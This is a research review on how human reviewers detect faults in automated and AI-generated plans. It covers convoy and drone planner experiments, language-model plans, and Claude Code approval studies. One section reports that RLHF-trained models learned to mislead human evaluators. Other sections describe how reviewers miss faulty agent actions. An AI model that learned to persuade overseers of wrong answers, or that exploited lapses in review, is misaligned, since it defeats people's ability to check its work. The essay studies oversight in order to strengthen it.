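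This is not evidence that people catch more mistakes, because a hurried person who always follows a reliable aid can get the best score while catching none, like the invented reviewer who approved every plan. Always following the aid may be the better policy if its rare mistakes are small, but probably not if one of them could kill someone.

These experiments support all three effects, but not equally well. Rieger and colleagues directly observed people checking less. Johnson and colleagues showed that automation is more useful when time is short, which fits the smaller trend among the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues found that people moved closer to the machine's answer, but did not show that they needed stronger evidence before rejecting it. A better test would use both sound and faulty plans, vary the deadline, and report both the detection rate and the false rejection rate.

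### When new plans keep arriving

Time pressure can come from a backlog of work as well as from a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually under pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a time limit on each one. Operators of uncrewed vehicles have a similar problem when a planner keeps proposing new plans.

Researchers at MIT studied the effect of time pressure on approval using the planner that Cummings, How and colleagues describe. One operator commanded a mixed team of vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The operator approved a list of tasks, and the vehicles divided these through a kind of auction, each bidding for the tasks it could do best. The planner was an optimisation program with fixed rules, so it could perform badly in situations those rules didn't cover.

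In the first experiment, the planner offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds if it calculated that the new plan was better. When it did, a button turned green and an alert sounded. The operator could then compare the new plan with the current one and accept it, reject it or try to change it. Meanwhile, the operator also had to identify targets, answer messages and approve weapon launches.

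More frequent prompts increased the operators' workload and worsened mission performance. About 35% of the participants said the planner frustrated them. Cummings and colleagues also found that operators who ignored the prompts and kept asking for new plans at other times had a higher workload and used the vehicles less effectively.

Operators who followed the planner's prompts may have been better at the task for other reasons, so their results don't show that operators should respond to every prompt. People with video game experience, for example, tended to work with the planner more and to perform better. The experiment also measured mission success, not how many faulty plans people caught.

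In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) then let operators choose how often the prompts came. Twenty-nine people, about a third with military experience, each completed three 15-minute missions. The prompts started 30, 45 or 120 seconds apart, and operators could use a dial to set any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or switch the prompts off.

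Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but their choices about how often to review plans stayed anchored to the starting value. The median interval over the whole mission was 30 seconds for missions that started at 30 seconds, 45 for those that started at 45, and 93 for those that started at 120. These figures leave out ten missions in which the operator switched off the prompts at some point.

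This mattered because missions that started with more frequent prompts went significantly worse. The operators regulated their workload by changing how often they switched tasks, but letting them adjust the interval between prompts didn't remove the effect of a poor starting setting. They also disliked waiting. They were most likely to change the interval when it started at 120 seconds, and on average they made it shorter.

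### How many plans can one person check?

The time between plans limits how many an operator can check properly. In an invented example, a full check takes 60 seconds and a new plan arrives every 45 seconds, so 80 plans arrive in an hour. An operator who does nothing else can check at most 60 of them, or 75%. If other tasks take up half of the operator's time, the limit drops to 30, or 37.5%. The MIT results don't show how many faulty plans get through when prompts come quickly.

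More generally, the largest share of plans that an operator can fully check is:

share of time spent reviewing × time between plans ÷ time for a full check

If the answer is more than 1, the operator has time to check every plan. The table shows the answer for each of the three intervals from the MIT experiments, still using the invented figure of 60 seconds per check.

| Time between plans | Operator only reviews plans | Operator spends half the time on other tasks |
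|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 25% |
| 45 seconds | 75% | 37.5% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 100% |

The real figures would be lower, because people lose time when they switch between tasks, and correcting a faulty plan takes longer than finding the fault.

Suppose a full check catches 80% of faulty plans. An operator who has time to check 37.5% of the plans, and approves the rest unread, will catch 30% of the faulty ones. Training the operator to catch every faulty plan they check would only raise that rate to 37.5%, whereas doubling the time between plans would raise it to 60%.

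The operator could instead spend 22.5 seconds on every plan and check 37.5% of each one. If every mistake were visible in a single step, and equally likely to be in any step, the detection rate would still be about 30%. But if the operator can only find a mistake by comparing two steps, such as where a robot is and where it picks up a ball, the chance of having looked at both is about 0.375 × 0.375, or 14%, so the detection rate falls to about 11%. The operator would catch more of these mistakes by checking a few plans fully than by checking part of every plan.

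This assumes that the operator looks at steps at random. An experienced operator might do much better by looking at the riskiest part of each plan first, or by choosing which plans to check in full.

Whether an unchecked plan goes ahead depends on the approval arrangement. The vehicles in the MIT experiments kept following the last approved plan until the operator accepted a new one, so an overloaded operator could leave a proposal unanswered. This is safe as long as the old plan still suits the situation. Under management by exception, a plan goes ahead if the operator has no time to read it.

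Operators can also save time by checking only what has changed since the last plan. If most of the steps stay the same, this might take 10 seconds instead of 60, and one person could keep up with a new plan every 45 seconds while spending half their time on other work. But a mistake approved once can carry over into every later plan as an unchanged step that nobody checks again. A step can also become wrong without changing, as when fog clears from a road that the plan still avoids.

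## Can clear presentation and good explanations make a faulty plan more convincing?

A reviewer without time for a full check may judge a plan partly by how it is presented. Clear wording, a tidy map and a sensible explanation can make a mistake easier to see, but they can also make a faulty plan look trustworthy.

Better presentation helps if reviewers catch more faulty plans without rejecting more sound ones, but it gives false reassurance if they approve more plans of both kinds. We need both the detection rate and the false rejection rate to tell which has happened.

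In a hypothetical example, reviewers see 100 plans, 10 of them faulty. With a plain display, they reject 7 of the faulty plans and 18 of the 90 sound ones. With a polished display, they reject 5 faulty plans and 7 sound ones. Correct decisions rise from 79% to 88%, but two more faulty plans get through. Sensitivity (d'), which measures how well reviewers distinguish faulty plans from sound ones, is about 1.4 with either display, so the polished display has only made them more willing to approve plans.

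### What the convoy operators saw

In convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues, a simple simulated agent called RoboLeader proposed detours. Each operator judged 18 of them over three half-hour missions, and six of the 18 were faulty. The researchers counted both the faulty detours that operators accepted and the sound ones they rejected, so the two kinds of error can be compared.

In a typical faulty plan, RoboLeader proposed a detour around a possible roadside bomb that the map showed on the convoy's road. But the commander had already sent a message that the area was clear, so the operator should have stayed on the road. This message was easy to overlook because a new one arrived about every 30 seconds and some were meant for other units.

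In the first experiment, 20 people saw RoboLeader's proposals without reasons, 20 saw them with reasons (such as a potential bomb), and 20 saw the reasons and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information.

All three groups had the map and the commander's messages, so even operators who weren't shown a reason for the plan had enough information to catch every faulty one. Operators had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so the decision itself had no time limit.

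The second experiment used the same three levels with 60 new people, but the map also showed dangers on the detour. The table gives the results of both experiments. The rates, d' and response bias (c) come from each group's average counts, as if each group were a single reviewer.

| Experiment and display | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d' | c (positive means reluctant to reject) | Average time to approve a faulty plan |
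|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no reason | 46% | 7% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 8.0 seconds |
| First: reason | 81% | 9% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 6.1 seconds |
| First: reason and time | 56% | 6% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 7.9 seconds |
| Second: no reason | 83% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.2 | 12.2 seconds |
| Second: reason | 85% | 32% | 1.5 | −0.3 | 14.4 seconds |
| Second: reason and time | 75% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 | 12.4 seconds |

### A short reason helped a great deal

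In the first experiment, seeing the reason raised the detection rate from 46% to 81% and hardly changed the false rejection rate. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Nine of the 20 people who saw the reason caught every faulty plan, compared with two of the 20 who didn't.

The map already marked the danger with an icon, so the reason RoboLeader gave added no new information. It probably helped by telling operators what to check. An operator who reads "potential bomb" knows to look for a message about a bomb, while one told only that RoboLeader recommends a change has to work out which of many messages matters.

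The operators who saw a reason decided no more slowly than the group that saw none. They also spotted about as many threats on the camera feeds and raised fewer false alarms there (16 on average, compared with 21).

Adding the time undid most of the benefit of showing the reason. The detection rate fell to 56%, significantly lower than with the reason alone (p = 0.016). In a simple t-test on the published averages, the group that saw both did not differ significantly from the group that saw no reason (p is about 0.4).

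Operators who saw the time approved many more faulty plans and slightly more sound ones, which fits false reassurance. But the increase for sound plans could be due to chance, and d' also fell, so the operators may also have become worse at telling faulty plans from sound ones. The report's figures conflict on this. The table above gives a false rejection rate of 6% for this group, while another table in the report implies 3%. The 6% figure fits the group's total scores better. If 3% were correct, d' would be about 2.1, and the change would mostly reflect a greater readiness to approve plans.

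### Did the extra detail bring complacency back?

Wright and colleagues conclude that clear presentation and good explanations did make faulty plans more convincing. The conclusion follows from their results in the sense that they counted every approval of a faulty plan as complacent behaviour. It is much less certain that the operators had become lax about checking.

The researchers treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, but operators who saw the time weren't quick. They took an average of 7.9 seconds to approve a faulty plan and 8.1 seconds to reject one. The fastest wrong approvals, at 6.1 seconds, came from the group that saw only the reason and made the fewest mistakes. (The report gives two conflicting sets of overall decision times for faulty plans, but neither shows a clear difference between the groups.)

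The extra information was a single number, so it is hard to believe one of the researchers' explanations, that too much information overwhelmed the operators and left them out of touch with the task. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the groups, and people who saw the time reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. They also answered questions about their surroundings better and tended to be better at predicting how safe their route would be.

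The researchers suggest that these operators may have neglected the route decisions because they were watching their surroundings. That could explain why they answered questions about the surroundings better, but not why they predicted route safety at least as well as the others.

The researchers' other explanation, that the time was ambiguous, is more convincing. They hadn't told operators how to use it. If a bomb report is four hours old, the danger may have passed, or the report may still be recent enough to act on. An operator who can't decide which is true may simply follow the agent.

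The spread of scores is what we would expect if people interpreted the time differently. Six of the 20 people who saw the time judged all 18 proposals correctly, and they were half of all the perfect scorers in the experiment. The other 14 approved nearly four of the six faulty plans on average. Among those who saw only the reason, the 11 who approved any faulty plans approved about two each. Seeing the time seems to have badly misled some people without harming the judgment of others.

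Another experiment could test whether ambiguity was the problem by teaching one group what the time meant and leaving a second group to guess. If it was, the trained group should do about as well as people who saw only the reason.

### The most helpful display was not the most trusted

Operators in the first experiment trusted RoboLeader most when they saw both the reason and the time, rating their trust at an average of 62 points out of 84. The average was 59 in the group that saw no reason and 54 in the group that saw only the reason. That last group also found the system the least usable, even though it caught far more faulty plans than the others.

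Seeing the reason may have made RoboLeader's mistakes more obvious, and people who notice mistakes have good grounds for trusting a system less. The helicopter pilots in Friesen and colleagues' experiment likewise preferred the display that led them to worse routes, so a designer who chose a display by asking users which they liked could easily pick the wrong one.

### More information can make people too suspicious

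The fuller map in the second experiment mainly made operators readier to reject plans. They detected 83% of the faulty plans even when no reason was given, but they also rejected about 31% of the sound ones, compared with 7% in the first experiment. When no reason was given, d' was almost the same in both experiments.

Wright and colleagues think the map contributed to this. It showed operators one piece of information about the original road and two about the detour, which gave them more reasons to reject the detour than to accept it. The researchers therefore warn against attributing the difference between the experiments solely to operators having more information.

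This time, the reasons barely improved operators' accuracy. RoboLeader's messages now listed every danger on both routes and how much weight it had given each one. Operators who saw these messages took about 12.5 seconds per decision instead of 10.9, and were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw no reason. An operator who accepted every detour would have been right 67% of the time.

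In the second experiment, adding the time lowered the detection rate again, from 85% to 75%, but this drop could be due to chance. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the extra detail does harm.

The reasons may have worked so much better in the first experiment because the messages were shorter. A few words gave the operator one fact to check. In the second experiment, the operator had to compare several dangers and their weights, which is closer to planning the route again. The researchers changed the map and the messages together, so the results can't confirm this explanation.

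### Plans written by language models

RoboLeader's reasons were a few words in a fixed format. A language model can write a whole plan in fluent sentences and give a plausible reason for every step, whether or not the plan would work.

*Plan-Then-Execute* studied 248 people working with a model on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight, paying by credit card and planning a trip. The model first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The study examined what happened when users took part in the planning, the execution or both.

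In earlier work, planning experts found that language models were poor at producing workable plans alone, but that their drafts could help a more reliable planning program find a solution. In this experiment, the user took over that program's role, which is difficult for someone who might not notice that a step is missing.

Taking part helped users repair poor plans and fix mistakes during execution, but in some tasks users made the plan worse. They also found the work mentally demanding and became less confident in their decisions.

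When reviewers can edit a plan, they can also introduce faults. The convoy operators could reject a sound plan, but they couldn't make it faulty. Suppose a travel plan checks the traveller's dates before paying for a flight. A user who deletes that check because it looks unnecessary has created a fault. Detection and false rejection rates wouldn't measure this harm, so researchers would also need to compare the quality of each plan before and after the review.

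Taking part also did not make users' trust match whether the result was right. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the model when it was wrong.

The suggestion is reasonable, but the experiment compared different kinds of user involvement, not plausible and implausible versions of the same plan. Users may also have trusted a plan more because they helped write it. Either explanation would be a problem for an organisation that treats a user's edits as proof that someone has checked the plan.

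### When a model learns what people approve of

The way developers train language models may make the models' mistakes especially hard to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This rewards correct answers only as far as people can recognise them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that a model trained on an imperfect reward of this kind learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. To test whether the imperfect reward caused this, the researchers also trained models with a perfect one. The question-answering model earned a reward only for correct answers, and the programming model only for programs that passed every test.

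The models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model was not rewarded for good explanations, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to say they were unsure.

A model can improve without becoming more convincing, and an unconvincing explanation can make people doubt a correct answer. If an organisation removed all explanation from its plans to avoid false reassurance, reviewers might reject more of the sound ones.

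These results suggest a risk for plan review but don't measure it, because the evaluators judged answers and programs. Programs do share an important feature with plans, which is that a mistake in one line may only show up when someone compares it with another. The researchers also changed the whole model, not just its writing style, so we can't tell how much of the persuasion came from fluent wording, fuller explanations or better-hidden mistakes.

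If the same thing happens with plans, the problem would differ from brittleness. The flight-planning program in Layton and colleagues' experiment made mistakes because it treated the forecast as certain, and nothing in its design favoured mistakes that pilots would miss. Training a model on reviewers' approval could favour mistakes that reviewers miss, because plans with obvious faults would earn less reward.

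### Which features make a faulty plan convincing?

Fluent wording may well make a faulty plan more convincing, but the evidence is indirect. People who plan carelessly often write carelessly too, so clumsy wording can warn reviewers of a bad plan. This warning may be missing when a language model writes the plan, because the model can word a bad plan as smoothly as a good one. Neither the convoy experiments nor *Plan-Then-Execute* tested the effect of wording by giving reviewers the same faulty plan in both fluent and clumsy versions.

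**Precise numbers** could also reassure people by making a planner's estimates seem more certain than they are. If a route's travel time depends on uncertain traffic, "47 minutes" sounds more reliable than "45 to 60 minutes", though the range better reflects the uncertainty. The nearest thing to a test with plans is the RoboLeader experiment, where adding a time to the messages coincided with more wrong approvals. But the experiment only compared messages with and without a time, and it was unclear what the time meant, so it doesn't show whether a precise figure misleads people more than a rough one.

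A map that looks clean may also make a faulty plan more convincing. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) offers guidance to designers of military displays. Its techniques include leaving out some data to frame the rest and obscuring detail to reduce visual noise. It also lists techniques that could expose a weak plan, such as marking exceptions and showing uncertainty.

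Cha and colleagues want displays to give operators as much critical information as possible with as little effort as possible. But designers don't always know which details will be critical. If a planner is brittle, the detail that would reveal its mistake may be one its designers thought unimportant, and a cleaner map could leave it out.

In the flight-planning experiment, pilots looking at the national map easily missed how close the computer's route came to the storm. But the pilots who noticed were drawing their own routes, so the map may not be the only reason the others missed it.

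Stated confidence affects how people judge simple plans. In the Recommender experiment, students caught a smaller share of the faulty plans labelled "highly confident" than of those labelled "somewhat confident". Those labels were accurate, though, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would respond if a planner sounded confident without a track record to justify it, as a language model can.

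*Plan-Then-Execute* cites work by Zhang and others on single answers, in which people saw an AI system's confidence in its predictions. The researchers concluded that helping people match their trust to the system's reliability was not enough to improve their decisions. People also need knowledge that the system lacks, because knowing that an answer might be wrong doesn't by itself help them find the right one.

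The strongest evidence from plans is about explanations, and their effect seems to depend on whether they give the reviewer anything to check. Suppose a planner sends a convoy north and explains that this route offers the best balance of speed and safety. The reviewer can agree or disagree but has nothing specific to look up. If the explanation is instead that a bridge on the southern road is closed, the reviewer can find out whether it has reopened.

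An explanation that people can't check may still make them feel they understand the plan. The background section of *Plan-Then-Execute* describes research on this "illusion of explanatory depth", in which explanations from an AI system lead people to think they understand the system better than they do. The section also reports that explanations have reduced over-reliance in some studies and under-reliance in others, with little consistency between settings.

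Even when an explanation is detailed and relevant, people can rely on it instead of checking the plan themselves. In Loft and colleagues' experiment, for example, people used their calculator less when they saw more of the decision aid's reasoning.

### The case for explaining more

Despite worries about persuasion, much of the research on transparency is encouraging. Bhaskara reviewed five early studies for the Australian defence department and found that operators generally did better when they could see an agent's reasoning. Wright and colleagues say their first experiment agrees with work by Helldin and others (2014) and Mercado and others (2015), in which access to the machine's reasoning improved people's performance.

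This is good evidence that explanations can improve decisions overall, but the results vary much more when researchers count the faulty plans separately. RoboLeader's short reasons raised the detection rate by 35 percentage points in the first convoy experiment, while its much longer reasons in the second raised it by only two points. The Recommender's graphs barely changed the detection rate, and the rate fell in the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others.

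The large gain in the first convoy experiment fits the pattern from the base-defence experiments, because operators could compare RoboLeader's reasons with independent information in the commander's messages.

The second convoy experiment fits the pattern less well, because its operators also had the commander's messages. They caught 83% of the faulty plans even without explanations, which left less room for improvement. But they also rejected nearly a third of the sound plans, and the explanations didn't persuade them to accept more.

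## Do experience and a planner's good record make reviewers better or worse?

A third of the detours in the convoy experiments were faulty, so operators had good reason to check every one. With a better planner, reviewers see fewer faulty plans and may also catch a smaller share of them, though part of that drop can be sensible.

### Why rarer errors can lower the detection rate

Suppose a reviewer has a vague suspicion about a plan and wants to be right as often as possible. If half of all plans are faulty, the suspicion is enough reason to reject the plan. If only one plan in 50 is faulty, most plans that arouse the same suspicion are sound, so the reviewer will be right more often by approving them.

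Signal detection theory gives the best threshold. Let *p* be the error prevalence, *a* the loss from rejecting a sound plan and *b* the loss from approving a faulty one. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal spread, the average loss is smallest when the reviewer's response bias is

c = ln[(1 − *p*) × *a* ÷ (*p* × *b*)] ÷ d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. As *p* falls, c rises, which means the reviewer should be more reluctant to reject. The table applies this to a reviewer with a d' of 1.5, and gives the false rejection rate in brackets.

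| Error prevalence | Best detection rate if both mistakes cost the same | Best detection rate if approving a faulty plan costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% (23%) | 99% (76%) |
| 25% | 51% (7%) | 93% (49%) |
| 10% | 24% (1%) | 77% (23%) |
| 2% | 3% (under 0.1%) | 35% (3%) |

When faulty plans are this rare and approving one is as bad as rejecting a good plan, a reviewer with this level of skill can't do better overall than to catch 3% of the faulty plans, so such a low rate doesn't imply negligence. An experimenter who makes faulty plans rare and pays for each correct answer in effect gives reviewers a financial incentive to let faulty plans through.

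The students who used the Recommender moved their threshold less than would be optimal under this theory. They caught 74% of the faulty plans when the label implied that 40% of plans were wrong, and 64% when it implied 10%. Someone with the same d', about 2, trying only to be right as often as possible would have caught about 79% and 46%. The students' lower detection rate on "highly confident" plans is therefore poor evidence of complacency, though it would still be a problem in a job where one missed mistake could kill someone.

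People can also search less when errors are rare. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on visual search rather than plan review. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a find. If a plan reviewer likewise stopped reading before reaching the faulty step, d' would probably fall along with the detection rate.

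### What happens after a run of good advice

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen people decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. The participants used a simple aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some versions of the aid recommended a choice, while another only organised the information.

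At the higher reliability level, the aid's errors reduced people's accuracy more when it recommended a choice than when it only supplied information. At the lower level, errors from both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. A good record therefore seems most risky when the machine provides a finished answer, which fits what happened to the helicopter pilots in Friesen and colleagues' experiment.

Other researchers study the first failure, which is the first mistake a machine makes after a run of correct advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system with the help of an automated aid. The aid gave correct advice for several trials and then failed without warning, giving one group wrong advice and another group none.

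Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy far more than missing advice did. People can see when advice is missing, so they know they have to make the diagnosis themselves. But a wrong diagnosis or a faulty plan looks just like the correct ones before it.

Each participant can encounter the machine's first mistake only once, so these experiments measure how many people miss it, not how often one person misses mistakes. They also can't separate the ability to spot errors from the willingness to reject advice. A participant who has seen only good advice may still be reading it carefully but need very strong evidence to reject it.

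Experiencing a machine's failures may only help people deal with failures of the same kind. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, people who had experienced missed alarms in training relied less on the alarms afterwards, but were no better at resisting a wrong diagnosis.

A machine's poor record can make people more likely to reject its correct advice, while a good record can make them more likely to accept its wrong advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024; first published online in 2023) calls these risks disuse and misuse. Its experiment tested whether showing the machine's reasoning would reduce both. Greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable automation but not from the more reliable automation.

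That is discouraging, because reviewers of a good planner are the ones who most need help with its rare mistakes.

### How much does a good record prove?

Thirty sound plans in a row are strong evidence that a planner doesn't often produce faulty plans. If 10% of its plans were faulty, a run like that would happen only about 4% of the time. But if 2% were faulty, it would happen about 55% of the time. A reviewer who has seen 30 sound plans can't tell a planner that never fails from one that fails once in every 50 plans.

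A long record of good plans is also weak evidence of how a planner will perform in new conditions, because a brittle planner can do very well in easy conditions and fail the first time they change. In Layton and colleagues' experiment, the flight-planning program gave pilots two good routes before it proposed the dangerous one between two storms.

Reviewers can also overestimate a planner's record because they don't know which errors they missed. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are faulty and a reviewer catches six. If nobody discovers the other four, the planner seems to have been right 94% of the time instead of 90%. If the reviewer approves every plan without reading it and nobody discovers the faults, the planner's record looks perfect and seems to justify approving later plans unread.

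### Do experts catch more than novices?

Expertise does not reliably protect reviewers from bad advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both experts and novices show complacency and automation bias. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (2007), Rovira and Parasuraman found that professional controllers did significantly worse at their main task when a tool for detecting conflicts between aircraft was imperfect, though that tool raised alerts and did not propose plans. Among the military planners who used Weasel, experts may have been more likely to copy its omission, but only five took part.

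In tests of machine-made plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, trainees without a checklist caught fewer errors than qualified physicists. The comparison is rough, and the gap could be due to chance. The gap was widest for wrong target coverage, which the trainees never caught.

But the physicists still missed most of the errors in the overall dose. Domain knowledge mainly helps reviewers recognise mistakes in the parts of a plan they look at.

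Newer evidence comes from coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent. A language model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. It also judged whether the session succeeded, and the strictest measure of success required hard evidence such as passing tests.

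| User's apparent expertise | Sessions with verified success | Verified success after running into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 4% |
| Intermediate and above | 28–33% | up to 15% (experts) |

Knowing the task seemed to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows which rules a script must follow can notice when it breaks one, even if they couldn't write the script.

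This probably overstates how much expertise helps people catch mistakes. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a user who caught an error was more likely to count as an expert, whatever they knew beforehand. Success also depends on how well someone describes the task, not just on how well they review the result.

### When familiarity replaces checking

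Knowing a planner well is different from knowing the subject. A reviewer who has used a planner for months may have learned where it goes wrong and can check those parts first, or they may have stopped checking because nothing bad has happened.

Experience seems to make Claude Code users check the agent less in some ways and more in others. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

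Users moved from management by consent towards management by exception. Reading fewer requests and watching the work more closely could catch more mistakes or fewer, depending on whether users notice a problem before the agent does something irreversible. The study compared users at different stages, so those who kept using the agent may have been more trusting from the start.

Familiarity can also change what people check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who carefully review an agent's plan as a substitute for reviewing its code. This saves a great deal of work, but even a flawless review of the plan won't catch mistakes the agent makes by departing from it.

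### Experts also reject sound advice

Professionals can be too suspicious of a machine as well as too trusting. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested this with 16 professional air traffic controllers. They first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by hand. Later, they were shown solutions to such conflicts that they believed came from a decision aid, and they could accept or reject each one.

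Half of the aid's suggestions were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were adequate but different solutions from other controllers. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other controllers' solutions and responded to them faster, but they still rejected their own almost 25% of the time.

Westin and colleagues examined three possible reasons with 14 controllers in a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*:

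- Controllers may not solve the same problem the same way twice.
- They may be biased against a solution because they think it comes from a machine.
- The display may present the solution in a way that makes it hard to recognise or judge.

Only the second of the three is distrust of machines. We can't tell them apart from the original rejections, because the controllers believed that every suggestion came from automation. If a controller had come to prefer another good solution, the rejection did little harm beyond the time it took. But a reviewer who often rejects sound plans can undo much of the benefit of a good planner.

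Trainees, like experienced controllers, can prefer familiar solutions. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports that nine trainees accepted solutions more often when the solutions matched their own strategy.

A plan's similarity to the reviewer's own solution is a reasonable sign that the plan is sound, but it would be a poor one if the planner and the reviewer shared a blind spot. If a planner learned to imitate its reviewer, the reviewer might approve its faulty plans as well as its sound ones. These experiments can't show how much that matters, because all the suggestions were workable.

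People also make too little use of good advice in simpler tasks. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley had people make yes-or-no judgements with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two more reliable aids improved performance. But the more reliable the aid was, the further people fell short of what they could have achieved by giving its advice the right weight. So a good record can make people rely on a machine more, but still less than they should.

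### What approval rates for coding agents show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to carry out an individual action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

It is tempting to read the first figure as proof that people miss nearly everything. But the share of proposals that people reject combines two kinds of decision:

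share rejected = *p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false rejection rate

We can work out a limit on the detection rate from an approval rate only if we know how many proposals are faulty, and Anthropic gives no such figure for ordinary use. If 1% of the commands are dangerous, users who reject 3% of all commands might be rejecting every dangerous one and about 2% of the safe ones, or they might be rejecting only safe ones. If 10% are dangerous, users who reject 3% can't be catching more than 30% of the dangerous ones.

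The 39% figure is just as ambiguous. Some of those plans were probably faulty, but a user can also turn down a sound plan because they thought of something they prefer. The figure suggests that people treat plans very differently from commands. A plan concerns what the user wants, which they know better than the agent does, and plans probably interrupt them less often than commands do.

The 97% also leaves out commands that never triggered a request. About half of active command-line users had created rules that let certain commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

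To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

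Some of this could be a sensible response to rare errors, but not because the testers required more evidence before rejecting a command. Someone who reads a clearly dangerous command needs little further evidence to reject it, so most of the testers probably hadn't read it properly. Not reading can still be reasonable when requests are almost always harmless and nothing is at stake. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and might have been more careful with files they could lose.

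Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Repeated approval may explain the fall, but testers who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 of them. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, and gave no false rejection rate for the testers. A command is a single action, so the test provides little evidence of how often people miss a mistake spread across several steps of a plan.

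Developers' own accounts suggest that even careful reviewers approve some actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

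Developers who knew about past failures didn't report more caution either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Those who knew about incidents may have been more honest about their habits, or may have received more requests than their general use of agents would suggest. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

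## What has been shown to help reviewers catch more errors?

Warning reviewers that a machine makes mistakes does not seem to help much. Developers who knew about coding agents' failures reported being no more cautious than those who didn't. An older paper, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Some other remedies do reduce the number of missed errors, but researchers have tested only a few of them on plans.

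### Letting people see the machine fail

Bahner and colleagues (2008) compared telling people about an automated aid's failures with letting them experience those failures. Twenty-three engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a simple automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it, so its advice included a short plan. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and recent trends.

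The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group, but raised no alarm for two of the ten for the other group. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Only told that the aid could fail | Also saw it miss two faults |
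|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute with no alarm showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that raised no alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that raised no alarm | 22% | 18% |

(The percentages for the first fault fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so a couple of results seem to be missing.)

After one real failure, the students who had only been told did almost as well as the others. The training mainly let people experience a failure before a mistake could do damage, which matters a lot if the first missed fault could kill someone.

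The training made no difference when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which is the error closer to a faulty plan. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. Students who had seen missed alarms watched the system more closely when there was no alarm, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did.

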